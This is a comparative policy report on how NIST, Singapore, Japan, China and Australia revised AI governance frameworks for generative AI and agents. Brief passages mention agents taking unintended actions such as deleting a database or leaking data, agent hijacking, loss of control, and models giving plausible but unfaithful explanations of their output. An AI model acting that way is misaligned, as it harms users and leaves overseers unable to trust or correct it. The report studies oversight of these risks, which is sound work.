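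Governments chose a new text again in November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits its signatories to advanced AI that is safe, secure and widely available. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that six countries and ten companies had signed, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, but not the United States, Google or Meta. The signatories promised external testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of warnings about serious incidents, both already in the code. Amending the code would have required American agreement. The Paris Call did not require it, but it does not cover Google or Meta, two of the largest developers. Drafters who write a new text to get around a reluctant government should first check whether the text is meant for that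 government's companies.

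## How the United States and Singapore added companion documents

The OECD, UNESCO and the G7 needed governments to agree before changing a text. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Singapore's regulators controlled their own frameworks and could have rewritten them soon after ChatGPT appeared. Both left the general text unchanged and published separate documents, first for generative AI and later for AI agents. NIST tied its companion to the numbered parts of the original framework, while Singapore wrote new frameworks that share little with the first one except a title.

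### The NIST framework and its four functions

NIST is part of the US Department of Commerce and mostly writes standards and guidance, not rules. In 2020, Congress told it to produce a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. NIST asked for public input in July 2021 and released version 1.0 in January 2023, so most of the drafting came before ChatGPT was released.

The framework divides risk management into four functions:

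- **Govern** covers an organisation's policies, responsibilities, training and tolerance for risk. It runs through the other three.
- **Map** means working out what a system is for, whom it could affect and what could go wrong. It should give an organisation enough information for a first decision on whether to go ahead.
- **Measure** means testing the system before release and regularly afterwards.
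- **Manage** means ranking the risks, deciding what to do about each, and responding when something fails.

NIST split the functions into 19 categories and those into 72 subcategories, each of which briefly states a result to achieve. Measure 2.11, for example, is that the organisation has evaluated fairness and bias and documented the results. NIST does not tell anyone how to do this, and it lets each organisation decide how much risk is acceptable. A company with a high tolerance for risk could follow the whole process carefully and still release a system that most people would consider unsafe. NIST's one firm limit is that development and deployment should stop when a system presents "unacceptable negative risk levels", such as imminent severe harm.

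Because the subcategories describe results, few of them depend on a particular kind of AI. Some covered issues before the international texts did. Govern 1.7 is about decommissioning systems safely and Manage 2.4 is about deactivating systems that misbehave, both of which the OECD added to its principles only in 2024. The weak point, which general-purpose models also exposed elsewhere, is the reliance on a system's "intended purposes". Under Map 1.1, organisations document these purposes, and several later steps depend on them.

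NIST also planned for additions by describing "profiles", which apply the framework's four functions to a particular setting or technology. It gave the use of large language models as a possible subject, so the framework had a place for a document on generative AI before anyone had written it. Major revisions change the first digit of the version number and minor ones change the second, and NIST promised a table recording every change. A review with formal public input is due by 2028.

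### What the Generative AI Profile added

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required a generative AI companion to the framework. NIST consulted a public working group and circulated a draft with more than 400 possible actions, according to *Mitigating Generative AI Risks*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The final version, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), has 212 actions. NIST approved it on 25 July 2024, about nine months after the order and almost twenty months after ChatGPT appeared.

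The profile leaves the framework's text unchanged and adds a list of twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, with suggested actions for dealing with them. The last column of the table gives a judgement of which parts of the 2023 framework already covered each risk.

| Risk | What it covers | Closest part of the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Easier access to dangerous information or design help | None specific |
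| Confabulation | False content, confidently stated | Measure 2.5, validity and reliability |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, encouragement of self-harm | Measure 2.6, safety |
| Data privacy | Leaks of personal data, or inferences about people | Measure 2.10, privacy |
| Environmental impacts | Energy and other resources used by models | Measure 2.12, environment |
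| Harmful bias or homogenisation | Discrimination; output that is too uniform | Measure 2.11, fairness |
| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance, emotional attachment, needless distrust | Govern 3.2, human roles |
| Information integrity | Misinformation and disinformation | None specific |
| Information security | Help with hacking; attacks on the AI system itself | Measure 2.7, for attacks on the system |
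| Intellectual property | Copying protected work; exposing trade secrets | Govern 6.1 and Map 4.1 |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Sexual images of children or of adults without consent | None specific |
| Value chain | Third-party data and components that users cannot trace | Govern 6 and Manage 3 |

Nine of the twelve risks already fit reasonably well into the framework. The other three concern systems helping people make weapons, false stories or abusive images. The OECD's 2019 principles had much the same gap.

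NIST arranged the 212 actions under the framework's own subcategories. Each action has a code and one or more tags showing which of the twelve risks it addresses. An organisation that already uses the framework therefore does not have to learn a second structure. For example, it can look up Measure 2.7, on security, and find nine further actions for generative AI.

Only 49 of the 72 subcategories have any actions, and the subcategory on defining human oversight (Map 3.5) has none. The working group had limited itself to governance, testing before release, incident disclosure and content provenance (tracing where content came from and how it has changed). As a result, roughly a third of the actions are tagged for information integrity and four for environmental impacts. NIST said it might fill the gaps in later revisions.

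NIST also limited the profile to risks with existing evidence and set aside "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems. This kept the document credible in 2024 but meant it would soon be out of date. For example, the section on weapons cites research which found that language models gave minimal help with planning biological attacks beyond what a search engine offered. That finding was about the models of the time and is not a reliable guide to those of late 2026. Because it is in a companion document, NIST can replace it without changing the core.

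### One risk from framework to action

Confabulation is NIST's word for what most people call hallucination. The profile attributes it to next-word prediction, since a likely sentence can be false. In one of NIST's examples, a summary of a patient's records contains invented information and leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. A hospital that wanted to use a chatbot for such summaries could apply the framework to this risk as follows.

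Under Govern 1.3, an organisation decides how much risk management it needs based on its tolerance for risk. The profile's matching action is to set minimum performance thresholds and check them before approving release. The hospital might, for example, allow an invented fact in no more than one summary in a thousand, though NIST does not supply a number.

Under Measure 2.5, the organisation shows that the system is valid and reliable. Under the profile's actions for this measure, the hospital should not generalise from narrow or anecdotal tests, so it could not treat a good score on a medical licensing exam as proof that the chatbot summarises well. It should also verify the sources and citations in the system's output before and after release. In practice, staff would trace the statements in a sample of summaries back to the patients' notes.

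Under Manage 4.1, the organisation monitors the system after release, and the profile lists confabulation among the things to monitor. Related actions include recording errors and near misses, and retraining or withdrawing a model that performs outside the limits. The hospital now has a threshold, a test, a log and a rule for stopping, which the words "valid and reliable" did not provide.

Eighteen of NIST's 212 actions carry the confabulation tag, and none of them falls under Map. This is odd, because Map is where an organisation works out who could be hurt. One Map action recommends fact-checking the output, but NIST tagged it only as information integrity, so a hospital that filtered the list for confabulation would miss it.

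The profile is less helpful to someone whom a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime. Measure 3.3 of the framework calls for a way for affected people to report problems and appeal outcomes. The profile lists five actions under that measure, which concern impact assessments, user studies, bias, training materials and feedback on provenance. None covers how to answer a complaint from the accused person, so the framework's unchanged 2023 wording serves that person better than the profile's text for generative AI.

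### A revision ordered by a new government

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025. This ended the mandate for the profile, but organisations can still use the profile because it is voluntary. Under the administration's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, NIST is to revise the framework to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". The text of the plan is in ETO's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a Georgetown University database of AI policies.

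The instruction appears under a heading about free speech and American values. The stated reasons are that developers should build AI with freedom of expression in mind, and that AI bought by the government should reflect truth "rather than social engineering agendas". Neither reason concerns a change in AI capabilities. Fourteen months earlier, the United States had joined other OECD members in adding misinformation and environmental sustainability to the OECD AI Principles. The American position had therefore reversed, although the technology's risks in these areas had not obviously changed.

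The framework contains little of the language the instruction targets, so the instruction, read literally, requires NIST to change only a few phrases. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, an analysis from a Georgetown research centre, pointed out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation or disinformation. It does not mention climate change either, although it counts harm to the planet as a risk and has a subcategory on environmental impact. It does mention diversity, equity and inclusion, in the wording of Govern 3 and in a list of experts who might help to design a system.

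The Generative AI Profile, a companion to the framework, has far more text to remove than the framework itself. It discusses misinformation and disinformation at length, citing a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon that briefly moved the stock market. It also compares the carbon emitted in training one model to that of 300 return flights between San Francisco and New York. Applying the instruction to the profile would mean rewriting two of its twelve risks and perhaps dozens of actions. It is unclear whether the instruction covers the profile, because the Action Plan names only the framework, but NIST's version rules treat companion documents as part of the same generation.

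NIST accepted the task. The web version of the framework's *Executive Summary* carries a notice that NIST is revising version 1.0, and it cites the Action Plan's instruction. The notice was still there in August 2026, thirteen months after the plan, although NIST wrote the entire profile in nine months. NIST may be making broader changes than the plan required, or the work may have had low priority.

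NIST answers to an elected government, and recommending priorities to companies involves political choices about which harms matter, so a new administration can reasonably want different priorities. But NIST had promised to update the framework through an open, "consensus-driven" process, with a formal review by 2028, and the White House decided what to delete before any review took place. Companies and foreign regulators that use the framework would have reason to trust it less if its vocabulary changed after each election. The practical damage so far looks small, because the subcategories on fairness, privacy and safety do not depend on the words that the White House objected to.

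A second political change in wording came on 29 September 2026, when Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", and "AI" with "SI". According to *AI by any other name?* (Dickey, 2026), an analysis for a privacy professionals' association, the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now. NIST updated its AI topic page the next day, and the page is now titled *Super intelligence*. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported in December that some agencies were still using "AI".

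The new term, "superintelligence", fits a risk framework less well than the old one. AI developers typically use it for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities, whereas NIST's framework also covers hiring tools and video-compression models. If NIST put the new term into the framework, readers would have to check the definition to learn that the text also covers ordinary software. Until it does, its 2023 and 2024 documents use the old term and its latest publications use the new one.

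### NIST's work on AI agents

NIST responded to agents in 2026 by issuing more separate documents. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft report on attacks against machine-learning systems, focusing on what it now calls "Agentic SI Systems". The draft classifies attacks by the stage of a system's life in which they happen and by what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and it describes ways to reduce the damage. It has a separate index for attacks on agents and is open for comment until 18 December.

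A week earlier, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting of more than 400 participants. The Action Plan that ordered the deletions also prompted this useful safety work. The report covers attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction or "unintended actions", which would include an agent deleting the wrong database. It lists future tasks, including updating NIST's cybersecurity guidance on handling incidents and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.

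The first document gives security specialists a common vocabulary, and the second records what participants thought was missing. Neither is a profile of the framework like the generative AI companion. A company that runs agents can learn from them how someone might hijack an agent, but not which of the 72 subcategories need more work because of agents. The 2024 profile doesn't fill this gap, since it mentions autonomous agents only as one item in a list of security threats. An agent profile with the same coding would be the obvious next step, and NIST could write it without waiting for the revised core.

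### Singapore's three frameworks

In the 2020 edition of Singapore's first framework, the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) organised its advice under four headings: internal governance, the level of human involvement, operations management, and communication with customers and others. Under the second, which is the most distinctive, a company weighs how likely and severe a harm would be, then chooses whether a person makes each decision, supervises and can step in, or stays out of it. PDPC published a self-assessment guide and a collection of company examples alongside the text, so Singapore was already using companion documents before generative AI arrived.

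The 2020 framework contained little guidance for companies that build models. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which includes PDPC, published a discussion paper on generative AI in June 2023. IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation, which IMDA had set up to promote AI testing, issued a draft framework in January 2024 and the final *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* on 30 May 2024.

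The generative AI framework has nine dimensions: accountability, data, trusted development and deployment, incident reporting, testing and assurance, security, content provenance, research on safety and alignment, and AI for the public good. Several match actions in the G7's October 2023 code. IMDA went further than the G7 on accountability by proposing to divide responsibility among developers, deployers and others according to how much control each has, as cloud computing companies do with their customers. It also raised the possibility of insurance for harms that nobody has clearly caused. For disclosure, it suggested a standard label, similar to a food label, with information about a model's data, test results and known risks.

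IMDA addressed the 2024 text to policymakers, companies, researchers and the public together, so it works well as a government agenda but gives firms little practical guidance. A bank that reads the section on insurance will learn what Singapore is considering but find few steps to follow, whereas the 2020 framework set out a sequence of them.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which IMDA launched in January 2026, also gives practical guidance to organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. It has four parts. First, organisations should assess the risks and limit them in advance by choosing suitable tasks and restricting agents' autonomy and access to tools and data. Second, they should make people meaningfully accountable and set points at which an agent must get human approval. Third, they should apply technical controls, such as tests before release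 and lists of approved services. Fourth, they should give users the information and training they need to use agents responsibly.

| | AI (second edition, 2020) | Generative AI (2024) | Agentic AI (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main readers | Companies that deploy AI | Policymakers, developers, researchers and the public | Organisations that deploy agents |
| Structure | Four areas | Nine dimensions | Four dimensions |
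| Human control | Choose how closely people supervise decisions | Spread across several dimensions | Set checkpoints for human approval |
| Main addition | Practical steps for applying ethical principles | Developers' responsibilities, provenance, incident reporting | Limits on tools, data and autonomy |
| Main weakness | Assumes that AI supports a particular decision | Few concrete steps for one company | Says less about those who build the underlying models |

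The agentic framework returns to PDPC's question about human involvement but applies it to the steps within a task. In 2020 a company chose a level of supervision for a type of decision, such as approving loans. An agent may take hundreds of small steps to finish one task, and a person who had to approve each of them would soon stop reading them. Checkpoints before the important steps, such as a payment or a deletion, use the person's attention better. The framework's emphasis on access also agrees with Osmond and Jego's argument that an agent's risk lies mainly in its permissions.

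Singapore gave the three texts the same name, but they have no codes like NIST's that let a company trace one to another. A firm that uses a generative model inside an agent that helps make lending decisions falls under all three frameworks and has to combine them itself. The drawback of NIST's method is that new material has to fit old headings. IMDA could start from what is different about agents, and probably wrote a clearer document as a result.

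### The price of a stable core

Adding a companion document is not always faster than revising the principles themselves. For generative AI, Singapore's IMDA took eighteen months from ChatGPT's release and NIST almost twenty, while the OECD took about seventeen to rewrite its principles with the agreement of all its members. IMDA and NIST produced much more detail, however. IMDA was faster on AI agents, with a framework in place in January 2026, a month before the OECD published its working paper on what the word "agent" means.

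Stability is the stronger argument for companion documents. An organisation that built its procedures around NIST's four functions in 2023 did not have to reorganise them when the generative AI profile came out in 2024, and could ignore the profile if it had no generative AI. Detailed advice on watermarks or red-teaming goes out of date fast, so it is better to put it in a text that an agency can withdraw without changing the rest of its guidance. Separate documents also limit the effect of mistakes. NIST's profile covers the subcategories unevenly, for example, but this does not affect the main framework.

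But each companion document gives readers more work. An American company that wants to deploy an agent built on a language model could reasonably consult the framework, its online playbook of suggested actions, the Generative AI Profile, the draft on attacks and the incident report. Large firms have staff for this, but NIST acknowledged in 2023 that small and medium-sized organisations might face different challenges in using even the framework. These organisations are also the most likely to read only one document.

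Readers will probably stop at the core document, which nobody has updated. NIST's definition of an AI system still does not mention content, and NIST defines generative AI in a separate profile. Singapore's 2020 framework does not cover agents. Publishing a companion reduces the pressure to revise the original, because the agency can answer that the new subject is covered elsewhere.

NIST could fix this with a minor revision, since it is already reopening the framework for political reasons. It could add "content" to the definition, replace the assumption of a single intended purpose in Map 1.1, and point readers to the profile. If it only deletes the words the White House listed, the first change to the core since 2023 will not address generative AI or agents. An agency that wants one current text for everybody has to rewrite the main document and release it as a new version, as Japan, China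 and Australia did.

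## How Japan, China and Australia issued new versions

Japan, China and Australia replaced older texts on AI with new versions. Japan has done this most often, issuing four versions of its guidelines for companies in less than two years. But Japan and Australia kept their 2019 statements of principles and reissued only the practical guidance that goes with them.

### Merging Japan's older guidelines

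When ChatGPT appeared, Japanese companies had three sets of official AI guidelines to consult. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) had written one in 2017 on developing AI and another in 2019 on using it. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) had a third on company governance, last updated in 2022. On 26 May 2023 the government's AI Strategy Council, a panel of experts, concluded that the spread of generative AI made it necessary to consider revising the guidelines.

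The two ministries decided to merge all three. According to METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver 1.0 Compiled* (2024), each ministry convened its own expert group, and together they released a joint draft for public comment in January 2024 and published version 1.0 on 19 April. The draft drew 3,947 comments, according to MIC's *Result of Solicitation for Opinions on the "(Draft) AI Guidelines for Business"* (2024). Version 1.0 came out almost eleven months after the council's conclusion and nearly seventeen months after ChatGPT. The OECD's revised principles came out about as long after ChatGPT.

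Japan's guidelines keep the values of its 2019 Social Principles (dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability) at the top, as goals that do not change "despite significant technological evolution". Ten common principles follow, including safety, fairness and transparency. Separate parts then address developers, "providers" that build AI into a product or service, and businesses that use it. A long appendix covers how to put the guidelines into practice. This structure lets the ministries rewrite the lower parts every year without reopening the debate about values.

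### Who decides on a new version

The ministries own the text and need no other government's agreement. According to March 2026 slides from MIC's secretariat, the ministry's AI governance panel does most of the drafting, and a parent body, the Conference toward AI Network Society, approves the result. METI runs a parallel expert group. Eleven of the MIC panel's 32 members work for companies such as Google, Microsoft and SoftBank. The others are mostly academics and lawyers, with a few from consumer and other groups. As with the OECD's questionnaire on the G7 code, some of the companies the text addresses help write it.

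The 2026 update followed a schedule. MIC asked for suggestions in October 2025, its panel met in December and February, and the ministries published version 1.2 on 31 March, the last day of the fiscal year. In *AIガバナンス関連施策の最新動向*, a METI official's presentation, 永野 (2025) put the pace at one or two updates a year but added that the ministries had not fixed a frequency. Even so, the wording is reviewed every year, whether or not there has been a surprise, while the G7 code has no equivalent review.

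| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 April 2024 | Merged three guidelines, covered generative AI and included the G7's Hiroshima commitments |
| 1.01 | 22 November 2024 | Minor update |
| 1.1 | 28 March 2025 | Updated the text and its references, including to the G7 reporting framework |
| 1.2 | 31 March 2026 | Added AI agents and physical AI, clarified who does what, revised the list of risks |

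The dates of the first three versions come from the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2025).

### What version 1.2 changed

The most recent version of Japan's guidelines, MIC and METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026), is the most substantial update, although its number suggests a minor one. It defines an AI agent as a system that "perceives its environment and acts autonomously to achieve a specific goal", though according to a footnote a certain degree of autonomy is enough. It also defines physical AI, which takes in information through sensors and acts on it, as a robot does.

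The definition of physical AI is flawed because, in the provisional English translation, it covers only systems that act "without human intervention". Read literally, this excludes a warehouse robot that waits for a person to approve each move, although the ministries also advise companies to build in this kind of human judgement. *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容* (2026), the MIC and METI's 12 March presentation of the planned changes, had a draft definition without that condition, so the ministries apparently added it in the last three weeks before publication. The flaw has little practical effect because the robot is still an AI system under the guidelines, but a tight annual deadline makes such slips more likely.

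The ministries listed new risks, including agents that take unintended actions, send internal data to outsiders, or give attackers more ways in. They advised providers to restrict an agent's permissions and tools, and users to check its records regularly. This advice resembles Singapore's framework for agents, but the ministries put it in the same document as their advice on other kinds of AI. They covered agentic AI, meaning several agents working together, in a footnote and a short warning that it could amplify risks. They plan to define it in a later year.

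In an addition for developers, the ministries point out that when a language model gives reasons for its output, it generates plausible reasons rather than describing how it reached the decision. A company that audits an agent by reading the agent's own explanations could therefore be badly misled.

Version 1.2 also clarifies who is responsible for what:

- A company that adjusts an existing model with further training counts as a developer. If it also sells the resulting system, it is a provider as well.
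- Connecting a model to a database that it can consult is the provider's job.
- Developers train a model to behave in line with human intentions, and providers add safeguards such as filters and carefully designed prompts.

These distinctions make it easier to assign responsibility for general-purpose models and are more detailed than the OECD's 2024 wording on adapting existing models.

At a meeting on 5 March 2026, some members of METI's expert group asked for further changes. They criticised the security principle for calling only for measures that were reasonable given the technology of the time. They suggested naming specific measures, such as running agents in isolated environments, and adding fail-safe design for physical AI. They also asked for a basic position on how responsibility divides between an agent and the people around it. With less than four weeks left, there was little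 time to make these changes. The English *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2"* (MIC and METI, 2026) still summarises the security principle in the same general terms.

Annual updates have left gaps. A footnote to the accountability principle encourages companies to respond to people harmed by AI "evaluations, judgments, recommendations, or predictions", but this list omits generated content, as the OECD's 2019 definition did. If a chatbot falsely accuses someone of a crime, that person has to rely on a more general clause about accepting comments on incorrect output.

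### How the Hiroshima commitments were written in

Japan led the G7's Hiroshima process, and the ministries included its results in the first version of the guidelines. Section D of the common part covers the G7's principles, while the part for developers and the appendix cover the code of conduct. This avoided a weakness of the G7's approach, which left the new code separate from the older principles companies were already using.

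Version 1.2 changed how Section D presents the G7 text. The MIC and METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.1* (2025) edition headed the section "Common Guiding Principles for AI Business actors involved in advanced AI systems". The new version names the G7's principles for all AI actors in the heading and reproduces them. The opening clause changed as follows:

- **Before:** "the business actors involved in advanced AI systems should comply with the following"
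- **After:** "Business operators involved in all AI systems should act in accordance with" the G7 principles

Read literally, this extends the G7 commitments from the most advanced systems to every AI system in Japan, including a small retailer's sales forecast. The practical effect is much smaller because the G7 principles that follow are about advanced AI systems and apply only where relevant. A diagram in the ministries' outline also still places the Hiroshima results under advanced systems. The ministries probably wanted to match the title of the G7 document, but a reader could easily conclude that the retailer has new duties.

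Copying the G7's wording makes it clear which commitments are international and which are Japanese. It also ties Section D to a text that the G7 has not amended since 2023. If the ministries want the section to cover agents or human oversight, they will have to add their own wording or persuade the rest of the G7 to amend the text.

### China's framework and its binding rules

China regulated chatbots before it published general guidance on AI safety. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT appeared. The measures bind companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. For example, these companies must use training data from lawful sources, and services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment.

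The AI Safety Governance Framework, by contrast, is guidance. National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which writes China's cybersecurity standards, released the first version on 9 September 2024. DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) describes it as a way to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's proposal for international co-operation on AI. The framework classifies AI risks and sets out measures against them. It covers AI in general, including uses outside the 2023 rules.

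National standards fall between the binding 2023 rules and the non-binding framework. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025, sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services. It is formally a recommended standard, but a company preparing for the security assessment would be unwise to ignore it. The 2023 rules and this standard are therefore a better starting point than the framework for learning what a chatbot company in China must do.

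TC260 released version 2.0 of the framework on 15 September 2025, a year and six days after the first. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, a China Daily article, reports that the preface attributes the update to breakthroughs in the technology. Three changes to its treatment of risk are important:

- **Open models.** Version 1.0 had warned that flaws in a model pass to the products that others build on it. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern in version 2.0 about people abusing open-source models. This matters particularly in China, whose companies publish many of the best models that anyone can download.
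- **Loss of control.** Sheehan and Singer found growing concern here too. The subject was not new, since TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* already listed the possibility of AI becoming uncontrollable in future. In version 2.0, TC260 made preventing it one of the guiding principles.
- **Indirect effects.** TC260 added a category for the wider consequences of using AI, such as effects on employment and emotional dependence on chatbots.

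Both versions also covered misuse. In 2024 TC260 was already concerned that AI would help people without expertise make weapons. The main change in 2025 was its attention to open models as a way this could happen.

The official language shifted in the same direction. In 2024, TC260 wrote that AI "presents significant opportunities to the world while posing various risks and challenges". Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* translates the regulator's 2025 announcement, which described the aim as "a safe, trustworthy, and controllable AI development ecosystem". The changes to the list of risks are better evidence than this comparison, because the later phrase comes from the announcement and not the framework, and Chinese officials had called for controllable AI well before 2025.

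Version 2.0 is also easier to use. It gives specific technical recommendations for each stage of an AI system's life, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. A developer can look up what to do during training or after release, whereas Jiang describes the first version as a static list of risks.

Sheehan and Singer call the framework a standards roadmap, which is probably the best description of its status. Companies do not have to follow it, but it shows which subjects the committee is likely to write standards about next. A new version of a voluntary text can therefore influence companies in China more than its legal status suggests.

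### Australia's shorter guidance

Australia's eight AI Ethics Principles of 2019 remain in place, but the government has changed the practical guidance. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard*, published on 5 September 2024, set out ten "guardrails" for organisations that develop or deploy AI. On 21 October 2025 the government replaced them with the Guidance for AI Adoption, which has six practices.

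The table compares the two by their headings, with the guardrails in shortened form. The matches are a judgement.

| Guardrail in 2024 | Closest heading in 2025 |
|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | 1. Decide who is accountable |
| 2. Risk management | 3. Measure and manage risks |
| 3. Data governance and security | None |
| 4. Testing and monitoring | 5. Test and monitor |
| 5. Human control | 6. Maintain human control |
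| 6. Telling users about AI | 4. Share essential information |
| 7. Letting people challenge outcomes | None |
| 8. Openness along the supply chain | 4. Share essential information, in part |
| 9. Record-keeping | None |
| 10. Engaging the people affected | 2. Understand impacts and plan accordingly, in part |

The Australian government says it carried over all the old practices, and it provided a table showing where each one now appears. The guidance has a short version of about ten pages and a detailed version, the implementation practices in the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025). The lawyers Bloch, Guyot and Griffith (2025) noted in *Governance doesn't stand still* that the new text added implementation steps and covered developers' responsibilities. The guidance as a whole is therefore not clearly shorter than the earlier standard.

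Headings still matter, because a small business will probably read the short form and perhaps only its table of contents. A heading that told companies to let people challenge outcomes would have helped someone whom a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime. Companies now have to look further into the guidance to find that advice.

Guardrail 5 called for "human control or intervention", which the new practice simplifies to "Maintain human control". The new phrase is easier to remember, but the old one also covered people who can step in without directing the system, which is a more realistic description of how people supervise AI agents.

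The Department of Industry, Science and Resources attributed the change to companies that wanted "clearer, simpler and more actionable advice". A 2025 survey cited by the law firm Maddocks offers evidence that they needed it, since 78% of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI but only 29% had put responsible practices into effect. The survey does not show that the ten guardrails caused this gap. Companies may have lacked staff or a reason to act, which a shorter list would not fix.

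A less flattering explanation is that the government was retreating from regulation. When it published the voluntary standard in 2024, it also proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses, and the standard prepared companies for them. In *Australia launches new AI guidance*, the law firm White & Case called a replacement after only 12 months "somewhat surprising" and thought it raised questions about the mandatory plan. Those doubts proved justified in December 2025, when the government published a National AI Plan that relied mainly on existing laws.

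The government then returned to legislation in 2026, with a different target. In July it announced an Office of AI and new Australian Standards for AI (Gupta, 2026, *New Australian Standards for AI promise creative protections and datacentre rules*). In September the prime minister's department opened a consultation on AI training and large data centres with its paper *Getting it right* (PM&C, 2026). The proposals include safety conditions and incident reporting for companies that train frontier models, and the government intends to legislate in early 2027 (Neely, 2026, *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*). From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act will also have to disclose in their privacy policies when software makes, or substantially helps to make, decisions that could significantly affect someone.

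The Australian revision simplified the guidance for ordinary businesses and retreated on high-risk uses. If the 2027 legislation follows the consultation, companies that train frontier models will face binding safety conditions, while those that use AI to screen job applicants will mostly have voluntary guidance, existing law and the new disclosure duty.

### Keeping up with new versions

Issuing new versions regularly keeps the main text current. Japan's general guidelines, for example, define AI agents, whereas NIST covers them only in separate documents. But companies have to notice each new version and work out what changed.

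In MIC's 2025 survey of companies, 81% of respondents said their department knew of the Japanese guidelines, but only 46% had used them in AI governance work. Use had risen from the previous year, though some of the rise may be because the sample now included members of the AI Governance Association, who are more likely than most to use such guidelines. Every respondent came from a company in one of five industry associations, so use among Japanese companies generally is probably lower.

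The main complaints were about length and vagueness. One respondent thought the volume of text made the overall picture hard to grasp, and another compared the main part to a dictionary when companies wanted instructions. The ministries planned a guide to using the guidelines and a chatbot for searching them, but did not shorten the text. These tools will help people find a passage but will not reduce what they are expected to know, and each year's additions make the problem slightly worse.

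The benefit of merging the guidelines is also shrinking as the government issues new ones. Under a 2025 law to promote AI, the Japanese government adopted another general guideline that December, addressed to everyone who develops or uses AI. There are also separate guidelines for government purchasing and AI security. A Japanese company now has several newer guidelines to read alongside the two ministries' merged text, which is close to its situation in 2022.

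Australia shortened its guidance but made its versions harder to track. In 2026 the government renamed the guidance Essential AI Practices and moved it to a new website, so organisations have had three names to follow in less than two years. A copy of the short form on that site, the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025), still has the old title and date. The department's page on the 2024 standard now has a notice that it is "no longer in use". A company that wrote the ten guardrails into its supplier contracts in early 2025 has to decide whether to renegotiate those contracts to match a text that supposedly contains the same practices.

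Japan's approach is the most helpful of the three. For version 1.2 of its AI guidelines, the ministries published an English copy that shows deleted and inserted wording together, so a company can quickly check whether its own rules need to change. Most of the edits are rephrasing, but the new opening of Section D is a significant change, even though the version number only moved from 1.1 to 1.2.

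## What prompts a revision and how long it takes

Lawyers use the term "pacing problem" for the tendency of rules to change more slowly than the technology they govern. For a single text, the problem can be measured by its revision lag, the time between a change in AI capabilities and the adoption of a text that responds to it. The adoption date is easy to find, but the lag varies widely depending on which of several reasonable starting dates is used.

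### When to start the clock

The OECD Council adopted its new definition of an AI system on 8 November 2023. That was:

- about 20 months after March 2022, the date of the GPT-3.5 result in the data of Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress (GPT-3.5 is the family of models behind the first ChatGPT);
- 343 days after OpenAI released ChatGPT;
- about seven months after April 2023, when the OECD published an analysis of large language models;
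- 23 days after the OECD's digital committee approved the draft.

The public release of the new systems is usually the most useful starting point, because that is when people began to encounter them under the old wording. Counting from the first official analysis measures how long a body took to act once it had studied the subject, while counting from a formal mandate measures only how fast its staff can draft, so a body that was slow to ask for a draft can still look quick. NIST, for example, finished its Generative AI Profile 269 days after President Biden ordered it, but 603 days after ChatGPT appeared.

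The lag for generative AI can be measured from a release date because one product made the new abilities obvious to everybody, but no single release did the same for AI agents. Auto-GPT, an open-source program that let GPT-4 plan and carry out a series of steps, appeared in March 2023, and OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser, in January 2025. Singapore published its framework for agents in January 2026, nearly three years after Auto-GPT and about one year after Operator. The shorter lag seems fairer, because few people got useful work out of Auto-GPT.

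### The intervals

The table counts from ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. The last two columns count from whatever decision came closest to a formal mandate.

| Text | Adopted | Days after ChatGPT | Closest thing to a mandate | Days from mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 code of conduct | 30 October 2023 | 334 | Leaders' request, 20 May 2023 | 163 |
| OECD definition | 8 November 2023 | 343 | No dated decision | – |
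| Japan's guidelines, version 1.0 | 19 April 2024 | 506 | Expert council's conclusion, 26 May 2023 | 329 |
| OECD principles | 3 May 2024 | 520 | Council's instruction, 22 May 2019 | 1,808 |
| Singapore's generative AI framework | 30 May 2024 | 547 | Discussion paper, June 2023 | About 360 |
| NIST Generative AI Profile | 25 July 2024 | 603 | Executive order, 30 October 2023 | 269 |
| Australia's Voluntary AI Safety Standard | 5 September 2024 | 645 | Government's interim response on AI, 17 January 2024 | 232 |
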